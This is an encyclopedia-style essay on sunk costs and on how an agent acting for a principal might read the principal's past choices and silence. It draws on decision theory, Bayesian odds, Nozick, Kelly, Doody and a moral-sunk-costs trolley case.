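# Sunk costs and a principal's past choices: what the past should count for in a present decision

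## What are sunk costs, and what does it mean to condition on a principal's past choices?

A sunk cost is a cost that someone has already incurred and that no available option can recover. Most economists and decision theorists hold that sunk costs should have no bearing on what to do next, a rule called the bygones principle. For an agent who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, the past also includes the principal's choices. What the principal approved, refused or let pass without comment may show what he or she wants. To condition on those choices is to revise one's beliefs about the principal's aims in light of them. The two topics have mostly been studied separately, but both matter whenever an agent has to decide whether to continue something half finished, since the principal who is paying usually knew about the spending and could have stopped it.

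In *Sunk Costs*, Bass uses a standard example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A couple have paid a non-refundable deposit of $100 for a weekend at a resort. Half-way there, both feel slightly ill, and they agree that they would enjoy the weekend more at home. The $100 is sunk because it is gone whether they drive on or turn back. If the resort would refund half the deposit to anyone who cancelled that evening, only $50 would be sunk, and the couple should count the other $50 when deciding whether to drive on. They should also count the petrol for the rest of the journey, since they have not yet burned it.

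In decision theory an agent is anyone who makes choices, but in law an agent acts for another person, the principal, as a lawyer does when negotiating a settlement for a client. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), both must agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a definition from a US federal appeals court, depends on control over the manner and means of the work, so a builder who picks his own methods might not count as an agent. This section uses a looser sense, in which a principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts and whose aims the agent should serve.

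An omission is something the principal could have done earlier but did not do, such as objecting, cancelling or giving an instruction. For example, a homeowner who sees the decorator open a tin of green paint and walks on has omitted to object. If the homeowner were at sea and out of contact, the decorator would also hear no objection, but this would not be an omission because the homeowner could not have objected.

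### The contractor and the silent client

Suppose a wholesaler sets aside $100,000 and hires a contractor to write stock-control software. After twenty weeks the contractor has spent $60,000 on a half-written program that nobody could use or sell. Tests have gone badly, and the contractor now doubts that the software will ever cope with the wholesaler's orders. Stopping today would leave the wholesaler with the remaining $40,000. The contractor has sent the wholesaler a report on spending and progress every Friday, and has described the failed tests in these reports since the twelfth week. The wholesaler has never objected.

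A contractor deciding whether to go on faces two separate questions: whether the money already spent matters, and whether the client's silence does. If he disregards the past and considers only what the last $40,000 can buy, he may be following a sound rule about money. But if he applies the same rule to twenty weeks of the client's behaviour, he could be ignoring his best evidence of how much the client wants the software.

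Expected utility is the usual tool for comparing such options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces it with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the walker, say 10 for a dry walk with free hands, 7 for a walk with the umbrella in any weather, and 0 for a soaking. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With a 40% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is less than 7, so the walker should take it. With a 20% chance of rain, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 8, so the walker should leave it.

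The contractor can do the same calculation, using dollars in place of utility. Suppose the software has an even chance of working. If working software is worth $90,000 to the client, finishing it is worth $45,000 on average, which is more than the $40,000 that stopping would save. If working software is worth only $70,000, the average falls to $35,000 and the contractor should stop. Neither calculation includes the $60,000. The contractor doesn't know how much working software is worth to the client, so he has to estimate it, and the client's past behaviour is an obvious source of evidence.

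Decision theorists represent a sequence of choices as a decision tree. At a choice node the chooser picks a branch, at a chance node chance determines what happens (such as whether it rains), and each path ends at a terminal node, which stands for an outcome. Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), draws a tree for a night at the opera. Two weeks ahead, you either buy a $100 ticket or do not. If you do not, you end up at home with the $100. If you do, you reach a second choice node on Saturday evening, where you can go to the opera or stay at home without the $100. The branch on which you kept the money is still part of the tree, but you can no longer reach it. Separability, the formal version of the bygones principle, requires that unreachable branches make no difference to the choice.

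The contractor's tree also has branches of this kind. On one of them, the client read the report in week twelve and stopped the work. That branch is now as unreachable as the unspent $100. But the client passed it up, and that may bear on what the client wants today.

### Three roles for the past

Nobody disputes that the past has effects. Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* describes someone with a large mortgage who is considering a less demanding job. The old decision to borrow matters only because of the payments still to come. Similarly, the contractor has only $40,000 left because he spent $60,000. The disagreements are about three other ways the past might matter once the options and their consequences are laid out.

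A past cost might be a reason in its own right. Bass defines honouring a sunk cost as treating having incurred it as a reason for action, apart from any expected consequences. Doody's test is to ask what you would do if you had found the opera ticket on the pavement, with everything else about Saturday evening unchanged. If you would have stayed at home, but you go because you paid, you are honouring a sunk cost. The contractor does the same if he finishes the software because stopping would waste $60,000, when he would have stopped had he been given the half-written program for free. Ignoring the past in this role means giving the thought of waste no weight when comparing the options.

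The past might instead be evidence about something still unknown. As Kauppinen remarks, a person whose last few diets failed should expect little of the next one unless he changes something. The failures matter here only because they help predict how the next diet will go. In another of Doody's cases, a customer with no interest in opera asks the ticket booth to change a $1,000 bill, and the clerk absent-mindedly hands over nine hundreds and a non-refundable ticket. This customer has lost $100, just as the willing buyer has, but only the willing buyer's loss is evidence of what he wanted and expected when he bought the ticket two weeks ago. The $60,000 may be evidence for the contractor too, because if it bought less than half of the planned features, $40,000 is unlikely to buy the rest. Ignoring such evidence would mean refusing to learn from the past, and a person can learn from it while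 giving sunk costs no weight.

The past might also contain a binding commitment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Ulysses foresees that the sirens' song will change what he wants, so he has himself tied to the mast. He cannot ignore that decision later, because the ropes have removed the other option. A promise is different because the person who made it can still break it. Bass imagines having promised to take in a neighbour's mail and then falling ill, so that the trouble of doing it exactly balances the neighbour's mild annoyance if he does not. Most people would think he should still do it because he promised. Similarly, if the contractor has signed an agreement to deliver the software, he may owe it to the client, or at least owe the client a conversation about it, even if the $60,000 is irrelevant.

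Whether a past act was a commitment can depend on what the person had in mind. Doody contrasts two people who buy the same opera ticket at the same price. The first finds opera tedious but wants to become someone who enjoys it, and buys the ticket to make himself go. The second only wants the option of going if he feels like it. If both stay at home, only the first abandons a plan. The line between a commitment and a plain sunk cost is also disputed. Bass argues that the usual grounds for calling it irrational to honour sunk costs would also make it irrational to keep some promises.

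The client's silence can play these roles too, though not equally well. It may be evidence that the client is content. It may bind the client, if someone who watches work go on for twenty weeks without objecting loses some of the right to complain about it later. It is harder to see how silence could be a reason in its own right, apart from any evidence it gives of the client's wishes or any obligation it creates.

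### Conditioning, in odds

When the past serves as evidence, there is a rule for how far it should move a belief. Conditioning means replacing the probability of a hypothesis by its probability given what one has observed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the requirements that normative decision theory places on a rational agent. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Odds of 1 to 4 on a hypothesis mean one chance that it is true for every four that it is false, which is a probability of 20%. Bayes' rule is then

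posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds of the hypothesis before the observation, and the posterior odds are its odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

A buyer is test-driving a used car of a model in which one gearbox in five is faulty, and the gearbox grinds. If 60% of faulty gearboxes and 10% of sound ones grind on a short drive, the likelihood ratio is 60% ÷ 10% = 6. The prior odds of a fault are 1 to 4, so the posterior odds are 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%. Counting cars gives the same answer. Of 100 such cars, 12 of the 20 faulty ones grind and 8 of the 80 sound ones do, so 12 of the 20 cars that grind are faulty.

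A buyer who hears the noise and concludes that the gearbox must be faulty is overconfident, because sound gearboxes are common and some of them grind. If sound gearboxes ground as often as faulty ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the noise would not be evidence either way. An agent conditions on a principal's past choices in the same way, but the hypothesis is about what the principal wants or knows. The hard part is estimating the likelihood ratio, which for the silent client depends on how often a client who wanted to stop would have said so.

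### Where the ideas came from

The English economist Philip Wicksteed gave an early and very clear account of sunk costs in *The Commonsense of Political Economy* (1910). He describes a man who has installed machinery that can make only chairs, and who then finds that tables would have paid better. The man can scrap the machines or go on making chairs, and he should go on if his wood, money and skill would yield nothing better elsewhere, "however bitterly he may regret" the purchase. Wicksteed separates two meanings of "cost of production". The first is the resources that have already gone into a thing, which have no influence on its value. The second is the alternatives still open that one must give up to make it, now usually called opportunity cost, and this is the cost that guides the maker. Steele (1996), in the journal *Ethics*, derives the modern doctrine about sunk costs from this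 idea.

Wicksteed wanted the chair-maker to remember his mistake in buying the machines. The purchase no longer counts as a cost, but it still matters a good deal because it taught him what chairs sell for. He will therefore not replace the machines when they wear out.

The phrase "Concorde fallacy" came out of biology. In 1972 Robert Trivers proposed a theory of how much animals invest in their young that emphasized not wasting past investment. According to Coleman and Gross (1991), in *Parental Investment Theory*, Richard Dawkins and T. R. Carlisle compared this reasoning in 1976 to the British government's spending on the Concorde airliner, which seemed to be based more on the money already spent than on any likely return. Within a few years, other papers described animals as committing the Concorde fallacy. Coleman and Gross think the label is misleading because a parent that has invested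 more in its present brood has less left for future ones, so past investment can be a useful guide to what the present brood is worth to it.

The idea of inferring a person's aims from their choices has a separate history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of decision theory's representation theorems show that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions of rationality, an observer could in principle recover their beliefs and desires from the choices they are disposed to make. Around 2000, computer scientists began to develop inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers the aims that would explain it. Later models put the person and the machine in a single game in which only the person knows the aim and the machine has to serve it. Each thing the person does, or could have done but didn't, is then potential evidence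 about what the machine should do.

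## Why does standard decision theory say to ignore what has been spent?

Suppose someone has spent 10 on a project. Finishing it would cost another 4 and bring in 6, while stopping would bring in nothing. If we include the 10 already spent, finishing loses 8 (6 − 4 − 10) and stopping loses 10. If we leave it out, finishing gains 2 and stopping gains 0. Finishing is better by 2 either way, and it would still be better by 2 if the person had already spent 1,000.

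The argument behind this has three premises. To choose is to rank the options that are open now, so only the differences between those options matter. No open option recovers the sunk cost, so it takes the same amount off the result of each. And taking the same amount off two numbers does not change which is larger. In symbols, let s be the sunk cost, and let option a bring in b(a) at a further cost of c(a). The total result of a is

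T(a) = b(a) − c(a) − s,

and for any two options a and a′,

T(a) − T(a′) = [b(a) − c(a)] − [b(a′) − c(a′)].

The sunk cost s has dropped out. If the proceeds are uncertain, their expected value replaces b(a), and s still drops out, provided that each extra unit of money matters equally to the person.

So including the 10 does no harm as long as it is charged to both options. The errors come from charging it to only one. Someone who stops because the finished project will have lost 8 is comparing −8 with 0, forgetting that stopping loses 10. Someone who refuses to stop because that would throw away 10 is charging the 10 only to stopping, and might finish even if the proceeds had fallen to 3, which would add 1 to the loss.

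Brennan and Hamlin (2009), in *Bygones are Bygones*, ask whether the rule to ignore sunk costs is an analytic truth, meaning one that holds by virtue of its words alone, or a claim that someone could reasonably deny. A cost that is the same under every option cancels out when the options are compared, but whether a sunk cost really is the same under every option depends on the case.

Bass traces the rule to Dawes's criteria for a rational choice, which must be based on the chooser's current assets and the possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities. A past cost may have changed any of these, but it has no other bearing on the decision. Bass illustrates this with a second couple on the road to the resort. They paid no deposit but set out with $100 less, so both couples now have the same money, the same wish to be at home and the same expectations of the weekend. If the second couple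 should turn back, so should the first. One can construct a similar case for any sunk cost, and Bass presents this as the core of the economists' doctrine, though he doubts that Dawes's criteria are complete.

### Separability

The bygones principle extends the rule from costs to everything else in the past, so a choice should depend only on what the available options can still bring about. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, give the formal version for decision trees. For any choice node n in any tree T, T*(n) is the part of T that begins at n, taken as a separate tree. Separability holds if the agent picks the same option at n in T as at the start of T*(n). In an earlier version under the same title, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005) explain that the choice at n may therefore not depend on how many nodes came before it, whether they were choices or chance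 events, or what the agent passed up at them.

In the example, the full tree begins with a choice between starting the project and not starting it. The smaller tree begins today, and its only branches are finishing and stopping. Its outcomes must be the same as those in the full tree, including how much money the person has left.

Economists rely on separability whenever they solve a long decision from the end. This method, called folding back, settles the last choice first, replaces it with the value of its best option, and then moves one step earlier. It would fail if the best last choice depended on how that choice was reached. Game theorists apply the same idea to several players when they require a solution to be subgame perfect, meaning that the players' strategies are in equilibrium in every part of the game that is itself a game.

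Separability is also an assumption in a well-known defence of expected utility theory, in which Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom with money-pump arguments. For example, a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can be led through a series of trades, each apparently an improvement, and end up back with A but with less money. Under separability, the agent in these arguments can still use everything it remembers to estimate what lies ahead, but abandoned branches can't count again once it has made those estimates. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post, therefore overstates the point when it objects that separability leaves the agent without a memory.

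### Cancellation and the sure-thing principle

Expected utility theory has a general property called cancellation, which lets an agent comparing two options ignore any state of the world in which both lead to the same outcome. The statistician Leonard Savage built this into his axioms as the sure-thing principle. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) states it for any two actions A and B and any two events E and F, exactly one of which will occur. If A is at least as good as B given E, and at least as good given F, then A is at least as good as B overall. The paper's example is a commuter who can cycle or take the train. If the two are equally good on a dry day and the train is better in the rain, the commuter should take the train without waiting for a forecast. The dry day adds the same term to each option's expected utility, so that term drops out of the difference, just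 as s did.

A branch that an agent can no longer reach works like the dry day. Cubitt and colleagues use a tree in which a person has a 75% chance of leaving with nothing and a 25% chance of getting to choose between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. Before the draw, the person can plan to take the gamble or plan to take the £8. Writing u for utility, the difference in expected utility between these plans is

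0.25 × [0.8 u(14) + 0.2 u(0) − u(8)] + 0.75 × [u(0) − u(0)].

The second bracket is zero, and multiplying the first by 0.25 does not change its sign. An expected-utility maximiser therefore plans to make the same choice it would make if it faced that choice in isolation, and has no reason to change the plan when it gets there. For such an agent, separability never conflicts with dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan it judged best at the start. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* examines the converse question of how far the sure-thing principle follows from separability, dynamic consistency and related assumptions about behaviour in decision trees.

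Not everyone's preferences obey the sure-thing principle. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Each option can be represented as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. Whichever option one takes, tickets 1 to 89 pay $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. The two choices are identical if these tickets are ignored, so nobody who follows the principle could choose the safer option in one and the riskier option in the other. Whether people who do so are irrational is disputed, and they can get into difficulty when the choice comes in stages.

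People may nevertheless ignore the branches of a decision tree that they have already passed. In the experiment by Cubitt and colleagues, some students chose between the £8 and the gamble straight away. Others had only a 25% chance of reaching that choice, and had to pick either one safe square on a screen or six in a row to get there. The gamble attracted 56% of the 48 students who chose straight away, 48% of the 50 who had survived the single pick and 52% of the 46 who had survived six. The differences were not statistically significant, and only 4 of these 144 students mentioned the past when explaining their choice. Yet many students in the experiment violated expected utility theory in hypothetical questions. About 54% preferred a 75% chance of £30 to a certain £18, but 88% preferred the riskier option after the experimenters cut both probabilities to a fifth, which under the theory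 should not change anyone's preference. However, groups of about fifty are too small to rule out a difference of ten percentage points, and the students who survived the picks had been lucky and had not paid for anything they might feel they were wasting.

### What past spending can still change

In the example that opened the argument, the project would have cost 14 at the outset and brought in 6, so the person should have turned it down. The same person should now finish it. These judgments are consistent because the 10 already spent has reduced the cost of finishing to 4. Doody gives an everyday example. Someone with a $100 opera ticket still looks forward to going, but would have stayed at home if the only way in had been a $1,000 ticket at the door. This person is not honouring a sunk cost, because having the ticket makes the evening much cheaper from now on.

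This can make it hard to tell good reasoning from bad. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer quote an executive who planned to start building nuclear power before opponents noticed, expecting that nobody would then stop the work with "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational because sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions. It is irrational if the steel and concrete count only as money spent. But finishing a half-built plant may also be much cheaper than building a new one, so the plan might work even on an official who ignored sunk costs.

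Spending can also use up the money or time needed to finish a project. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) lists financial and time constraints among the reasons why reacting to sunk costs can be rational. If the software contractor needs $50,000 to finish and has $40,000 left, he can't finish unless the client pays more. His twenty weeks of work may, however, have taught him enough about the client's warehouse to finish faster than a newcomer could. A costly failure may also have made the client more cautious about risk, and that caution counts because standard theory takes present preferences as given. The bygones principle permits all these responses, because each depends on a fact about the present or the future that the spending brought about.

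Wealth is a less obvious case, because here the sunk cost does not simply drop out of the calculation. Economists often represent caution about money by making utility the logarithm of wealth, so that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Imagine a café owner with $100,000 who can rent a festival stall for $30,000. A dry weekend would bring in $80,000 and a wet one nothing, and the two are equally likely. She would end up with $150,000 or $70,000. Working in thousands of dollars, the expected utility of renting the stall is

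½ ln 150 + ½ ln 70 ≈ 4.63,

while keeping her money gives ln 100 ≈ 4.61. She should rent the stall. Now suppose that she has first spent $40,000 on fitting out a bakery that turns out to be worthless. Renting the same stall would leave her with $110,000 or $30,000, and its expected utility is

½ ln 110 + ½ ln 30 ≈ 4.05,

while keeping her remaining $60,000 gives ln 60 ≈ 4.09. She should now refuse. The break-even point is a wealth of $75,000.

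The $40,000 reduces every outcome by the same amount in dollars but not in utility. It lowers the utility of a dry weekend at the festival by about 0.31 and that of a wet one by about 0.85, because she can least afford the loss when the stall fails too. The premise that a common term cannot change the ranking therefore doesn't always hold. It holds if she knows exactly what each option would leave her with, because the larger sum stays larger after any common loss. When the options are gambles, it is certain to hold only for some utility functions, such as one on which every dollar matters equally.

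None of this violates the bygones principle. A neighbour with $60,000 and the same attitude to risk should also refuse the stall, despite never having owned a bakery. So should the café owner if a burglar had taken the $40,000. Bass allows for this in his parallel case by giving the second couple $100 less to begin with. Cubitt and colleagues let each student make only one choice for real money, partly because of possible wealth effects.

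### The premises in dispute

The calculation with 10, 4 and 6 depends on describing outcomes without their history. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, an outcome includes everything the agent may care about in an action's consequences. If the person cares whether the 10 went to waste, stopping leads to an outcome that includes waste and finishing may not, so the past cost no longer affects both options equally. Doody raises a related difficulty. If leaving a ticket unused reliably makes someone feel guilty, it is unclear whether a fair comparison with a found ticket should include that guilt. Some philosophers defend honouring sunk costs by appealing to such concerns.

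It also assumes that we can learn nothing more from the past. The 6 is an estimate, and the 10 might be a reason to revise it. *Mnemonomics*, an economic theory of the sunk cost fallacy, concerns investors who may have forgotten some of their reasons for starting a project and can use the amount spent as a clue to its future profits. How the principal acted while the money was being spent may be another clue.

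The last assumption is that the agent is not bound by an earlier commitment, such as a promise. The parallel-case argument implies that a promise counts only through its consequences, so anyone who thinks it also counts apart from them must reject one of the argument's premises.

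## Can a past cost be a reason in its own right?

Philosophers who defend honouring sunk costs defend it only in some cases. Bass thinks the couple who paid the deposit should turn round. Robert Nozick, a well-known critic of the economists' doctrine that sunk costs should be ignored, allows that the doctrine may be the right rule for maximising profits. But both deny that it is always irrational to let a past cost weigh in a decision. Their arguments start from things that people reasonably care about, such as keeping a resolution or finishing a life's work. It is often unclear, though, whether the reason is the past cost itself or only something that goes along with it.

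### Binding a later self

Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, describes someone who wants to see many plays this year but knows that she often won't feel like going out when the evening comes. She buys tickets early, even though tickets would still be available at the box office on the night. Because she hates wasting tickets, she sees more plays than she otherwise would, and is glad afterwards.

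Nozick takes the theory behind this from the psychologist George Ainslie. A reward seems smaller the further off it is, and on some discount curves its apparent value rises sharply just before it arrives. Suppose a person divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days she must wait. On day 0, a reward of 4 due on day 10 is worth 4/11 ≈ 0.36 to her, and a reward of 10 due on day 13 is worth 10/14 ≈ 0.71, so she plans to wait for the larger one. By day 10 they are worth 4 and 10/4 = 2.5, so she takes the smaller reward. The two values are equal on day 9, so the temptation lasts only a day. Nozick sides with her plan because it reflects what she prefers most of the time, including afterwards.

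A person who expects to be tempted away from a larger reward can use her dislike of waste to resist. If she sinks money or effort into the larger reward while she still prefers it, giving in later will mean wasting them, and that may be enough to stop her. She might do well to refuse a pill that cured her of honouring sunk costs, since she would lose this way of resisting temptation. Nozick concludes that the general condemnation of honouring sunk costs is mistaken, because even if the tendency is irrational, a person can rationally use it to check another irrationality.

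Steele (1996), in *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, replies that these criticisms do not undermine the economists' doctrine. According to Doody, Steele's main objection is that Nozick has offered the wrong kind of reason. Someone offered a fortune to believe that the moon is made of cheese would have a reason to acquire the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the benefits of hating waste are reasons to be a person who hates waste, but they do not show that an unused ticket is a reason to go out on a wet evening when one would rather be at home.

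The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a related difficulty by asking whether someone can expect to honour a cost if her only reason for incurring it was to make herself honour it later. Nozick records the question in a footnote but doesn't resolve it. On the night, the theatre-goer may remember that she bought the ticket early just to make herself feel bound to go, and the feeling may then stop motivating her.

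Nozick also considers someone who has kept a rule, such as never eating between meals, through great effort. If she can't keep this rule after trying so hard, she can hardly expect to keep the next one, so she should not break it now. This looks like an ordinary prediction, but Nozick answers that it holds only because she is known to honour sunk costs, since otherwise the old rule would have no advantage over a new one. But her tendency to honour sunk costs is a present fact, and a friend who cared only about the future would take it into account and give her the same advice. A long run of success may also show that the rule suits her, even if she doesn't honour sunk costs.

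His last argument concerns people with no weakness of will. If others know that you will stick to a project even when a threat makes it costly, they have less reason to threaten you. In a friendlier example from the Prindle Institute (2022), you convince a doubtful friend that you will come to a concert by showing her the ticket you have bought. Steele's objection applies here too. A reputation for honouring sunk costs can be useful, but that does not make the cost itself a reason to continue once deterrence has failed.

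In *Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device*, Hong, Huang and Zhao (2018) model this kind of self-management as a game between a person's earlier and later selves. The later self gives extra weight to whatever is immediate (present bias), so she gives up too easily. The earlier self can take a costly action to signal that the project has a good chance of success.

In an invented example, a student must decide in June whether to prepare for an exam. Preparing takes effort worth 30 and passing would later be worth 100, but she counts anything in the future at half its value. In January she knows whether her chance of passing if she prepares is 80% or 40%. By June she has forgotten which, and remembers only that there was a one-in-four probability that it was 80%. Her average chance is therefore 50%, so the benefit of preparing seems to be worth ½ × 50% × 100 = 25. This is less than the effort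 of 30, so she doesn't prepare.

In January, however, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so she halves both. Getting her later self to prepare is worth ½ × (80 − 30) = 25 to her if her chance is good and ½ × (40 − 30) = 5 if it is poor. Spending 10 on textbooks she does not need is therefore worthwhile only if her chance is good. When she finds the books on her shelf in June, she can infer that her chance is good. Preparing now seems to bring ½ × 80 = 40, so she carries on. Books costing 3 would not have supported this inference, because she would have been willing to buy them even if her chance were poor.

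Hong and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment, and the results were consistent with their theory. *Sunk Cost Bias and Time Inconsistency* describes a later experiment in which sunk costs made subjects better off by getting them to put in more effort. These findings support Nozick's view that past costs can help people with poor self-control, but they do not show that a past cost is a reason in its own right. A strict economist would not object to what the student does in June, since she uses the books only as evidence of her chances.

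### Redeeming past efforts

Nozick has a simpler argument that doesn't depend on temptation. People do not treat the effort they have put into their work and lives as irrelevant, because such projects help define who they are. Doody reports that Steele distinguishes honouring a sunk cost from wanting to finish what one has started. Someone who wants to finish a novel can do so only by writing the remaining chapters, so her wish concerns something she can still bring about.

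Kelly (2004), in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past*, gives the past a larger role in present decisions. Kelly uses "redeeming" someone's past efforts to mean acting so that they will not have been in vain. Whether an effort was in vain can depend on what happens later, and people can reasonably want the sacrifices of others not to have been in vain. A government at war may therefore have some reason to fight on for the sake of the soldiers who have already died, though other reasons may easily outweigh it.

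Kelly rejects the obvious reply that past losses matter only because they help to predict what fighting on would achieve. *Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2020), an online summary, recounts his case of someone who already knows how each of her possible actions would turn out. She has nothing left to predict, but she may still need to know about past sacrifices to see which actions would redeem them.

None of this requires changing the past. Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* borrows an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto. In 1618 not even a perfect chronicler could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because it took another thirty years to make that description true. Bass makes a similar point about a half-written symphony. If the composer finishes it, the chords she wrote six weeks ago become part of a whole that makes them more valuable, instead of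 the opening of an unfinished work. Bass thinks this could properly decide whether she continues when her other reasons are nearly equal.

Kauppinen applies the idea to a lawyer, Jerry, who recovered from addiction in his twenties. Jerry can work for immigrants or for young people, and many of the young people have drug problems. Both jobs would do equal good and make him equally happy, and if he chose to work for immigrants, he would never think about his past again. It still seems reasonable for him to prefer working for young people, because the worst years of his life would then have contributed to something valuable.

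If finishing the earlier project, with 10 spent and 4 still to pay, would bring in only 3, stopping is better by 1. But if the person also places a value of r on redemption, meaning that the 10 will not have been wasted, finishing is better whenever r is more than 1. The person can still bring about or prevent that outcome, so in this sense redemption only adds a preference about the whole history of the project. Kelly could answer that this gets the person's motive wrong. A woman who tends her brother's grave does it for her brother, and it would be odd to say that she does it to satisfy a preference about histories. Even so, Kelly's argument depends on it being reasonable to value redemption, and the size of the past cost does not settle whether it is.

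Kauppinen therefore looks for a limit, and counts a past investment as sunk if nothing you can do will make a noticeable difference to its value for you. Suppose you have a $120 ticket for one band and someone gives you a free ticket for a band you like better, playing on the same night. Kauppinen agrees with the economists that you should see the band you prefer, because using the $120 ticket would not make buying it a noticeably better investment. Jerry, by contrast, can do a good deal to raise the value of his bad years. On this view it is still irrational to honour sunk costs, but fewer past costs count as sunk.

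Redemption also supports persistence less than it first seems to. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) repeats Gilbert Harman's observation that people often adopt new ends so that their past efforts will turn out to have been useful. Jerry does something like this, since he was not trying to help anyone when he was drinking. But if a new end can redeem the past, completing the old project may be unnecessary. The software contractor could redeem his twenty weeks by using what he learned to write a better program for another client.

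Escalation is also a danger if the value of redemption grows with the cost. Suppose that each attempt at a project costs 4 and has an even chance of bringing in 6, and that success is worth an extra 20% of whatever was spent before. With 10 already spent, another attempt is worth ½ × (6 + 2) − 4 = 0, so trying again is as good as stopping. If it fails, the total spent is 14 and the next attempt is worth ½ × (6 + 2.8) − 4 = 0.4. Each failure strengthens the case for another attempt, although the chance of success has not changed.

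### Past harms as a reason to stop

A past cost might also count against going on. *Moral Sunk Costs* concerns harm done to other people in a good cause. An example is a defensive war that has achieved nothing and has already killed as many civilians as its aims could have justified at the outset. In a simplified case, a trolley is heading towards five people, and you can pull a lever that has an even chance of stopping it safely. If that fails, the trolley goes round a loop, kills one person and heads for the five again, while someone else takes the victim's place on the loop. Suppose that saving five people justifies at most one expected death.

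If you resolve to keep pulling the lever until the trolley stops, the expected number of deaths is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, which is just acceptable. The calculation is the same after every failure, so if you look only at what lies ahead, you should still pull after ten deaths, or a hundred. The paper calls this the Prospective View. On the rival Quota View, past deaths count toward a fixed limit, so you would have to stop after the first death. This seems too strict, because it would forbid a second pull even if the lever now had a 99.9% chance of saving the five with no further deaths.

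The paper defends a compromise called the Discount View. On this view, each past harm reduces the weight of your reason to save the five, but never below a certain minimum. So you may always run a small enough risk to save them, but you may not keep running the same large risk forever.

Here a past cost does seem to count in its own right. You know the lever's exact odds, so the deaths are not evidence that the plan is bad, and they do not change what the next pull would do. The parallel-case argument still challenges this view. Suppose a stranger takes over the lever after ten deaths. If she may pull it when you may not, then what matters is who did the earlier killing. If she may not pull it either, the five have lost part of their claim to be rescued because ten other people died. Both answers are hard to accept, though perhaps no harder than pulling the lever for the hundredth time. One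 might also feel that the ten deaths make it more urgent to save the five, so that the ten did not die for nothing. The paper mentions this thought and sets it aside, but it shows that intuitions about past sacrifice can conflict.

### Hiding a bad bet

Doody starts from the fact that people feel they should honor sunk costs in some cases but not others. The reluctant opera-goer feels he ought to use his ticket, but someone who has hired an expensive raincoat for a camping trip feels no urge to wear it when the sun comes out. Both have paid for something they turned out not to want.

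Doody explains the difference through what he calls diachronic misfortune. You suffer it when your decisions lead to an outcome that you consider worse than one you could have reached by deciding differently. This can happen without any mistake, since a sensible bet can lose. If you stay at home with an unused opera ticket, anyone can see that you would have done better not to buy it. If you go, people may suppose that you wanted to go all along. Wearing a raincoat in the sun doesn't hide your misfortune, because everyone can see the weather.

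Doody argues that people have good reason to hide such misfortunes because they depend on others choosing to work with them. They look unpredictable if they change their minds and like poor judges if they lose a bet. Managers may keep a failing project going for similar reasons. Doody cites several studies in which people persisted more when they felt personally responsible for the original mistake, and others in which the effect shrank once it was clear that investing further would be worse than never having invested. He considers this evidence suggestive but far from conclusive, since other theories can explain many of the results. The economics paper *Rationalising the Past: A Taste for Consistency* gives a similar account, in which people regret a poor choice and then act to make it look like a good one.

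Doody thinks people care about telling a flattering story about themselves for its own sake, even in private. If they cared about it only for their reputation, it would be an ordinary forward-looking reason. In his view, people came to care about it because doing so helped their ancestors cooperate. He compares it to a taste for sweet things, which evolved because sugar provides energy but which makes it reasonable to enjoy an artificial sweetener.

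Doody considers the objection that this isn't honouring sunk costs. If unused opera tickets exploded, everyone who had bought one would have an excellent reason to go to the opera, but the reason would be the explosion. He replies that the link between paying and having a reason to go is much tighter in his account, because having paid is what makes staying at home look like a misfortune. Yet paying is neither necessary nor sufficient for having that reason. Suppose a stranger gave you the ticket and your friends all believe you bought it. As far as your friends are concerned, you have the same reason to go as if you had paid. If you did pay, but everyone including you has forgotten it, that reason is gone. The reason depends on how your history will look, which your choice tonight can still affect.

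### Commitments and promises

Someone three years into a doctorate who says that stopping would waste three years may be reasoning from commitment rather than weighing costs and benefits. In cost-benefit reasoning, no option has an initial advantage, and she should choose the one with the best prospects. If she is reasoning from commitment, she should continue unless she finds a good enough reason to withdraw, and her remark about the three years may be a way of saying how fully she has committed herself.

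This can be a sensible way to reason, especially when other people are relying on her or when reconsidering every week would mean getting nothing done. But a cost is different from a commitment. The customer who received an opera ticket instead of $100 in change bore a cost but had made no commitment. Someone who has just agreed to help a friend move house has made a commitment but hasn't spent anything on it. In both cases, the pressure to follow through depends on the commitment.

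The comparison with promises, which Bass presses further, is harder to answer. Suppose a man makes a promise to a dying friend, and nobody else knows about it. Breaking it would bring him a small gain and do no harm to his reputation. The parallel-case argument implies that he should take the gain, but most people think he should keep his word.

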